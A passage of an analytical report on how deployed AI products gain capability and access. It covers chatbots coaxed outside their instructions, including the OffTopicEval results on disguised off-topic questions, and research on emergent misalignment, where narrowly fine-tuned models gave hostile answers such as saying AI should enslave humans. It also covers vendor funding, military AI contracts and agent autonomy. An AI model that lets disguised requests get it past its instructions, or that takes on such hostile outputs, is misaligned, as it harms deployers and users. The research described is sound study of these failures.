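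Most developers of specialised products start with a general model and don't remove any of its abilities. Michaud and colleagues note that developers typically train a general model further for the task, because one general model can serve many applications. Others skip the further training and rely on written instructions. A software vendor can write a page of instructions about selling cars in an afternoon, while training a car-sales model from scratch would take a great deal of data and might produce a model that is worse at selling cars.

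A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website in 2023. Chris White, a software engineer shopping for a car, noticed that the bot was labeled "powered by ChatGPT" in the chat window. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, he wanted to see how general it was, so he asked it to write a Python script, and it did. Other people then tried their own requests. The Autopian described screenshots in which the bot gave code for solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and another conversation in which it appeared to recommend a Ford truck. The chatbot was gone from the dealership's website by the time that article came out.

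ChatGPT could write Python before the dealership put it on its website, and it gained no abilities from being used to sell cars. The customers had found an existing ability that the bot's instructions didn't block.

The chief executive of Fullpath, the bot's vendor, told Gizmodo that the logs showed people working on the bot for hours, and that it had resisted many attempts to make it misbehave and never disclosed confidential data. He had an interest in defending the product, but screenshots posted online do underrepresent the bot's refusals, because people tend to share the ones in which it writes code rather than those in which it steers the conversation back to cars.

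Some of the newer screenshots may be fake. In 2026, social media users claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug programs for free. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source familiar with the matter who said that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the images were probably fraudulent. Chipotle said a similar post about its own bot, Pepper, was Photoshopped, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. Gizmodo, however, described developers who had used Pepper for coding, including one who connected it to an open-source programming tool. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so Pepper is a poor example for either side.

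Other cases are better documented. The Information reported that Sierra, an AI start-up, apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got a chatbot built on Sierra's software to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. The reporter then found that bots on two other companies' websites would also answer off-topic questions. Fast Company describes how people got past the shopping instructions of Rufus, Amazon's retail assistant, in late 2025 and early 2026. In one test, Rufus refused to help find an ordinary item of clothing but listed places to buy dangerous chemicals. So instructions can block the intended job while allowing something else.

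### How often restricted assistants answer off-topic questions

We can't calculate a rate from anecdotes, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured one in *OffTopicEval* by turning 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, into 21 kinds of single-purpose assistant. Each assistant's instructions listed its role, what it could discuss and what it must refuse, and gave examples of proper refusals.

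The researchers first asked the assistants 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then had another model rewrite the questions to look relevant to each assistant's job while still asking for the same information. For example, a question about prime numbers might be rewritten for a medical scheduling assistant as a problem about appointment slots. Finally, they checked whether the assistants still accepted questions that were part of their job, because an assistant that refuses everything would also get a perfect refusal score. The table shows the English results for six of the models.

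| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Proper questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 29% | 99% |
| Mistral (24B) | over 99% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 94% | 18% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 80% | 36% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 70% | 4% | over 99% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 25% | 2% | over 99% |

The results for plain questions show that instructions can work well when a customer openly asks for something outside the model's job. White's request for a Python script was a plain one, and the best of these models would probably have refused it. Disguised questions were answered most of the time by every model in the table except Mistral, which also refused more than a quarter of the proper questions. Adding text to the prompt that referred the model back to its instructions helped a good deal, with a reported gain of 41% for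 Llama-3.3.

The rates describe models from 2024 and 2025 that were restrained only by their instructions. A company may use a newer model or add a separate filter that checks each question before the model receives it. The disguised questions were deliberate attacks, and Lei and colleagues didn't measure how often real customers try them. The plain rate is probably the more useful guide for a dealership whose customers mostly ask about cars, though the disguised rate might be more useful if the dealership has just become famous on social media.

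### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights, whereas instructions do not. Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning can have surprisingly broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version of their paper, gives the main results. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code,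 compared with 0% for the original. Its output when prompted for philosophical thoughts included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and found it in other models too.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still a real change for a model that learned only from code, but it is less than a third of the number most people quote.

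Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the largest replication so far. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences. Another AI model scored the completions. Almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the comparison was meant to isolate the effect of the flaws in the code. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

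The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, showed it in both training runs. Three showed it in one run, and seven showed it in neither.

The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's customers can't inspect GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, but training it much more gently removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill.

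Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable. Their evidence for this is good for code, but their medical results are less encouraging. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of performance on the task. However, the test sentences dealt partly with safety and harm, so poor scores may reflect the recklessness the models were trained to show rather than broader misalignment.

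Other teams have found high rates of misalignment after training on data unrelated to programming. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with narrow medical, financial and sports training gave misaligned answers outside their own field 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. These results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to code, though the rates can't be used to rank the fields because the teams used different questions and scoring methods.

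A company adapting a model for customers might accidentally train it on bad data, since old company code can contain many security flaws. Good data may not be completely safe either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

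### Changed behaviour and new ability

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly, but it doesn't support the claim that such training adds broad ability. After fine-tuning, the models wrote hostile sentences when nobody had asked for anything hostile. They could almost certainly have written the same sentences before, for instance if a novelist had asked for a villain's speech.

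The activation-steering experiment gives some direct evidence for this reading. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original Llama model and added it to the misaligned version while it was running. Depending on the method, the misaligned rate fell from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, and scores on a separate honesty test rose above those of the original model. The repair was only partial, but a pattern taken from the original model would hardly have worked in the misaligned version if fine-tuning had replaced the original's way of representing honesty.

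In another sign of continuity, Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers afterwards. Narrow fine-tuning can also remove abilities and habits, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment partly as a loss of earlier safety training.

A deployer should still worry about the change. If a firm tests a coding assistant, gives it access to company servers, and then fine-tunes it on the firm's own programs, the assistant's capability and access may be unchanged, but the earlier tests no longer show how it behaves.

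Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code is a more plausible way for narrow training to improve other skills. A model rewarded for correct proofs may learn to check its intermediate steps and abandon an approach that isn't working, and both habits could help it review a contract or plan a delivery schedule. The general improvement in commercial reasoning models doesn't show whether this happens, because developers train them on many kinds of task at once. Researchers could test it fairly by training a copy of a model further on mathematics alone, then comparing it with the original on law, medicine and planning. They would also need to check whether the copy had learned something new or had only become more likely to use a method that the original could follow when asked.

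Even strong evidence that narrow training gives a model broad ability would apply mainly to models that were already broad. A language model that learns to check its work in algebra can also use that habit on contracts, because it can read both. A network that takes only satellite images as input and outputs only wheat tonnages has no other kind of task on which to use such a habit.

### What raises a product's capability after launch

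Replacing the model inside a product can suddenly change what the product can do. If a vendor moves its car-sales assistant to a newer general-purpose model, the assistant may get better at writing Python as well as discussing cars, even though the dealership didn't want it to write Python. The model's developer decides what the new version can do and when to withdraw the old one, and the vendor usually decides when to switch. The dealership may have no say unless its contract specifies a version.

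The deployer usually decides which tools to add, because a useful tool often needs the deployer's data or accounts, though a vendor may include some by default, such as web search. A new tool adds only access and doesn't change the model's weights, but customers will reasonably feel that the product can do more.

Memory also doesn't change the model's weights. The software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt, so an assistant might remember that a customer needs room for a wheelchair. The vendor builds this feature and the deployer or the user switches it on, but much of what it saves depends on what users type. An owner can find out how much of an assistant's improvement comes from memory by deleting the notes and checking how much of the improvement remains.

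Further training on usage data does change the model. The developer or vendor decides whether to do it, though the deployer may be able to refuse to share its customers' conversations. The effect depends on what the trainer rewards. Rewarding every helpful answer would make the assistant better at the off-topic requests customers sent, while rewarding it for staying on the subject would make it worse at them. Fullpath seems to have preferred to keep its chatbot on the subject after the Chevrolet episode. Gizmodo reported that the company could now use the data from those conversations to strengthen the chatbot's purpose.

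## How do funding and sales shape what AI is connected to?

A deployer decides what its AI system can reach, but the companies that build and host the model have a financial interest in that decision because they spend heavily on computing and have to earn the money back. A model that does a customer's work usually brings in more than one that only gives advice, and it needs connections to the customer's files, accounts and software to do that work. Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others.

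### Computing costs

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that run AI models. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally on an analyst's blog, their capital spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of that pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but much of the increase is for AI. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

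AI developers rent much of this computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its leases and purchase commitments came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

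The payments stretch over many years, and Anthropic expects to grow, so the nearer bills may be a better measure of the pressure it is under. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

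Once a company has promised to pay for computing, idle chips cost it nearly as much as busy ones. It therefore gains from almost any extra use customers will pay for, including uses that require giving the AI more access.

Shareholders who want to push Anthropic in the same direction have few votes with which to do it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company run by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay its staff in stock.

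### Advice, work and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

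Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose an analyst at the grain firm asks an assistant 20 questions a day, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens, for a daily total of 40,000. An agent that reconciles the firm's invoices might take 100 steps and process 20,000 tokens at each, because the model has to reread its instructions and earlier results every time. The total would be 2 million tokens, fifty times as many. Developers often discount repeated text, so the bill would be less than fifty times as large, but the developer would still earn far more from the agent than from the analyst's questions.

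Companies that sell computing expect this kind of use to grow. In April 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that agents were becoming the dominant workload, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report*, though he had an obvious interest in convincing them.

Anthropic's existing customers have been buying more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times what they did then. Among customers spending at least $100,000 a year, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to over 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

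Neither figure measures access. A law firm could spend nine times as much by letting nine times as many lawyers ask questions in a chat window. The group of large customers also grew from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, so the rise from 30% to 50% may partly reflect differences between new and existing customers. A better test would follow the same customers over time and count how many had let Claude change something in their systems.

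The last step, from work to connections, is almost true by definition. An assistant can advise on an overdue invoice if someone pastes in the text, but it needs access to the accounts to find the invoice and to a mailbox to send a reminder. The amount of access still varies a lot. The agent could save its reminder as a draft for a clerk to send, and the developer would earn almost as much from the tokens. The need for revenue therefore gives sellers a strong reason to want agents to read a customer's data, but a weaker reason to want them to act without approval.

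### McKinsey's survey of buyers

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people about their employers' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey counted only agents that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow, so the figures exclude tools that only chat.

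Over the same year, the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The share who reported an effect of at least 5% of that profit stayed at about 6%.

The survey doesn't show that the firms which scaled agents failed to profit, because the 40% refers to large organisations and the 37% to organisations of all sizes. The profit question also has a threshold, so a firm would be counted the same way if AI had added 1% to its profit last year and 4% this year. Respondents did report lower costs in particular departments, and 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

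The flat profit figure suggests that many deployers grant access based on an estimated gain, since they can't yet see one in their accounts. They may therefore give too much weight to examples from competitors or salespeople.

Organisations can also pay for agents out of their existing software budgets. About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. About 20% said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. Token costs may therefore limit the connections that developers can sell.

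### From a coding assistant to an office assistant

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was useful to programmers because it could read a project's files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. These abilities are not specific to programming and can also be used for tasks such as renaming photographs.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which it presented as Claude Code for work other than coding. The announcement said developers had soon begun using Claude Code for many other jobs. The user picks a folder, and Claude can read, change and create files in it, for example to turn screenshots of receipts into an expense spreadsheet. Anthropic warned that Claude could also delete files if its instructions led it to.

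Claude Code has also expanded into documentation, analysis and file creation through reusable instructions and MCP connections, according to Sacra, an investment research site. Anthropic sells a separate product that searches a company's code for security flaws.

The underlying model could already do office work, so this is a clear case of an existing ability being turned into a product. Whether access widened depends on the user. An accountant who had only typed questions into a chat window gave Claude much more access by opening a folder to it. A programmer who moved from Claude Code to Cowork may have given it less, because a folder holds less than a whole computer.

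Customers seem to have found the new uses first, and Anthropic then made them easier to buy. Enterprise users who don't code brought in less than $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Most office workers don't code, and an assistant that processes their files could raise that figure a good deal, so Anthropic had a good reason to sell one. Either customer demand or the search for revenue would lead us to expect a product like Cowork, so we can't tell from its release which mattered more.

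### Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-known case of a military AI programme that grew. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up with a memorandum in April 2017. Analysts had far more drone video from the campaign against Islamic State than they could watch, so the team's first task was to help them by using software to detect and classify objects such as vehicles.

Google supplied some of the technology. After thousands of its employees protested, Google told staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Other companies continued the work, and the data analytics firm Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System. This software shows detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map, and helps military staff choose targets and pass them to a unit that can strike. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central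 Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's object detection had helped find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria.

The table lists the main additions. The later amounts are ceilings the Pentagon announced for Palantir's contract, and don't include everything the government spends on Maven.

| Year | Function | Users | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Detecting objects in drone video | Analysts in the campaign against Islamic State | About $70 million in the first year, according to press accounts |
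| 2024 | Combining many kinds of sensor data and supporting the choice of targets | Several US military commands | Up to $480 million over five years |
| 2025 | The same, with a version for NATO | More than 20,000 people in the US forces, as well as NATO's operational command | Ceiling raised to about $1.3 billion |

Engineers added maps, other sensors and links to weapons units around Maven's original object detector, so the name "Maven" now covers much more software than it did in 2017. These additions gave the programme new functions and access, while the original network mostly got better at finding objects.

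It is also doubtful that Maven expanded beyond its original purpose. In his memorandum, Work described drone video as the first task and told the team to bring together the department's other AI projects in intelligence. Someone who read it in 2017 could have predicted much of what followed. A Google engineer who had heard only about the drone video might reasonably have felt misled, but the department had put its wider aim in writing from the beginning.

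After Google left, the programme had a different supplier but much the same direction. Its budget grew along with its functions, and the Pentagon, which paid for it, wanted more functions. Palantir surely encouraged the Pentagon to buy more, but public contract notices don't show who proposed each addition.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes the AI strategy that the Pentagon launched on 12 January 2026. One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, covers agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The project shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it isn't an example of a narrow system that widened, because these would be new systems with wide reach from the start.

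### Company rules on military use

AI developers can use their terms of service to restrict what customers do with a model, even if the model is capable of more. Several have loosened those terms for military customers.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. After the Maven protests in 2018, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the list in February 2025. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

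Relaxing a company's rules removes an obstacle to connecting its model to new systems, but doesn't itself connect the model to anything. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The order of events is consistent with companies relaxing their rules to win contracts, but it is equally consistent with the companies' own explanation, and these contracts are probably small compared with their other sales.

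### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic also relaxed its rules for national security customers, but kept two limits. The resulting dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusual because the seller refused the customer's demand for wider use.

Claude was already running on the military's classified systems under a pilot contract when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how it could be used. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes the dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic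 three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February. He declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The department argues that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its officials point out that law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

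According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what the department's suppliers do. These limits are broader than the two in the court's account, and he may have been describing different terms.

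Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers the legal argument by saying that the law permits too much. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, as Just Security explains, and doesn't count this as mass surveillance. A language model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals, which analysts would never have time to do by hand. "Any lawful use" would include this if it is lawful. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic also argues that Congress wrote the supply chain law to deal with hostile foreign suppliers, and that the department used it to punish the company for its public views on safety.

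The department based its designations on two laws, and each side has won one case. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, supply updates that changed its behaviour.

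In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion therefore remained in force in late November 2026. It covers the department and the work that contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may still use Claude.

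Anthropic kept its limits even though it estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Its total revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. With so many other customers, it could afford to turn one away, but a company that badly needed the contract might have signed.

The refusal also did little to limit what the military can do with AI, since by May eight other companies had agreed to supply it. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

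### What holds sellers and buyers back

Wider access also brings a risk of liability. A developer may be sued if its agent deletes a customer's accounts, and so may a deployer whose agent harms someone else. They can use contracts to shift the loss between them, but not to eliminate it.

Insurance turns the risk of a rare loss into a yearly bill. The grain firm in the earlier example faced a 1% annual chance of losing $50 million, which a manager could ignore for years. An insurer might charge $800,000 a year to cover it and offer a discount if a trader approved every order above some limit. The firm would then have a reason to keep requiring approval even if nothing had ever gone wrong.

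This works badly for the largest losses. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned in its share filing that its insurance may be insufficient, and that it might not be able to get any insurance against a catastrophic incident. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If the grain firm has assets of $60 million and a failure costs other people $400 million, the firm can lose only the $60 million, so the threat of being sued for the full amount adds little to its caution.

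Security reviews affect access more directly. Before a large company connects new software, its security staff usually ask what data the software needs, where it will go and how to cut the connection. A seller that asks for read-only access to one mailbox will probably pass the review sooner than one that asks for access to the whole network. Sellers who want quick sales therefore have some reason to ask for little at first, though they may ask for more once the customer depends on the product.

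Customers' trust matters for the same reason. An agent that sends one embarrassing email can cost the seller a contract worth far more than the email's tokens. Buyers also have to trust that the supplier will still be available. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors who had built Claude into their work for the Pentagon now face possible breaches of contract and disruption to their services. A cautious buyer might use connections that work with any model, which protects it if it loses a supplier but doesn't change the total amount of access.

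Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight a developer gives to these costs. After reading Anthropic's filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a prospectus is written to attract investors and may be a poor guide to what a company would do in an emergency.

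### Does the money come first?

Funding could widen AI's access to other systems. Companies that buy more computing than customers have asked for would have to find uses for it, so they would switch connections on by default, cut prices and press customers to adopt agents. Access could instead follow demand. Customers would grant the connections needed for the work they want done, and investors would pay for more computing because they see the sales. Better models could also drive both funding and access by making agents more useful to customers and more attractive to investors.

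In 2026 the sellers seemed to be short of computing. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs it much more than computing under long contracts. It wouldn't have done that if it had idle chips. Anthropic also didn't urgently need cash, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan.

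There is some evidence on the other side. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, so the company was already giving up some income to attract or keep business. Much of the computing capacity it has ordered has not yet arrived. If sales slow after that capacity arrives, the pressure to find customers for it could be much stronger than anything visible in 2026. For now, customer demand seems the better explanation for why access grows, and funding probably speeds that growth by paying for the products that make connecting easy.

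To separate the two, a researcher would need a change in funding or capacity that was unrelated to what customers wanted. Late data centres might provide one. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were delivering capacity late. A researcher could compare customers in regions with delays to similar customers elsewhere, before and after the delays began. If the share of customers who let agents change their data rose from 20% to 30% in the delayed regions and from 20% to 35% in the others, the extra capacity would account for about 5 percentage points of the larger rise.

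Even that result would be ambiguous, because a shortage might hold back both customers who wanted connections and sellers who were promoting them. The researcher would also have to record who started each connection and whether it came from a customer's request or a default setting. Sellers hold these records and could also run an experiment, giving half of new customers a product with its connections switched off.

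Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers offer another useful comparison. Nobody earns more when such a company's agents use more tokens, so the agents' connections should mostly reflect what the company wants. If these companies connected their agents as widely as paying customers did for the same jobs, the sellers' need for revenue would explain very little. The two groups may differ in other ways, however, since companies that host their own models often worry about who can see their data.

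## Are deployed systems being given more access over time?

AI systems as a whole have far more connections available to them than they did in 2024. It is much harder to find out whether a particular system has gained connections since its owner installed it, because the main studies count downloads, sessions or products, and the set of systems behind those counts keeps changing.

### Counting 177,000 tools

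The largest count comes from Stein's collection of public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added a public registry called Smithery and two popular lists. From the resulting 73,338 candidates, Stein removed duplicates, unpopular projects and anything that wasn't a working server, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

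An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each tool as a perception tool, an action tool or a reasoning tool, which only calculates or plans. It also labelled each server as general-purpose if it gave access to an unrestricted environment, such as a web browser, and as narrow-purpose if it connected to something more limited.

To check these labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 tools or servers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement on the general-purpose label, which six people checked, was weak, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3. The model put about a fifth of servers in the general-purpose group, so a person who called every server narrow would have agreed with it about 79% of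 the time.

Stein estimated use from download counts on two registries from which programmers install software, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools were 14% of all tools but 45% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included some ability to act. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

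General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50%, so programmers were choosing them more often. Coding agents have also made new connections easier to build. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

Most of the action tools support work with moderate consequences, such as administering computer systems, though finance is an exception. The early percentages also describe a small group of enthusiasts, because total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

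### What a download leaves out

A download records an installation, so a programmer whose test machine rebuilds itself every night might download the same server 30 times in a month and never use it. But an office worker who connects a mailbox to Claude through a ready-made connector usually adds nothing to the count. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, so the download figures lean somewhat towards programmers. Smithery's own users are probably also more technical than most people.

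Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers 20 tools that change things and 10 that only read, each download counts as 20 uses of action tools, even if the owner only uses it to read. The count also can't fall when someone removes a connection, so a firm that tried an email tool for a day could appear as a single download, just like one that has relied on it for a year.

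Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones, and applied that list to the server's whole history. An older calendar server that could only read appointments in December 2024 and gained the ability to create them in June 2025 would count as an action server from the beginning. Any tools it gained after 1 October 2025 would not be counted. If servers tend to add action tools as they age, both errors make the measured rise too small.

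The figures therefore show a change across the whole population of tools. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent that can only read data, and a year later 200 more firms each install one that can also change it. The share of agents that can change data has risen from zero to two thirds, although none of the first 100 agents has gained any access.

Public tools may still be an early sign of what ordinary users will get. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar connection into Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

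### How much freedom users give Claude Code

Download counts also don't measure how much autonomy users give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this using the company's records of Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until Claude stops working.

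Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why the two figures rise together, since someone who can refuse a bad command has little need to interrupt. But a refusal stops an action before it happens, while an interruption may come after it has started. This delay matters much more when the program is deleting a database than when it is making an edit the programmer can undo.

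The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The argument isn't conclusive, because the rise would also look smooth if people moved to each new model gradually.

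The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. One explanation Anthropic suggests is that the number of users doubled by mid-February, which brought in different people with different projects.

### Whether heavy users were different from the start

The rise in automatic approval could also come from changes in who is using the product. Anthropic plotted the approval rate against the number of sessions people had completed, and people who complete 750 sessions may always have been different from those who stop after 20. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day, which few casual users would do.

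In an invented example, 1,000 people start using the program. 800 always approve actions by hand, 200 always approve them automatically, and nobody ever changes. Most of the people who approve by hand give up because they find the program slow, so only 90 of them reach 750 sessions, along with 60 of the others. People who approve automatically were 20% of those who started but are 40% of those who reach 750 sessions, the same rise that could appear if people had learned to trust the program.

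This is surely too extreme, because manual approval was the default and everybody who used automatic approval had to switch to it. Some people probably switched after a few weeks of clicking "yes", but an experienced engineer might have switched on the first day.

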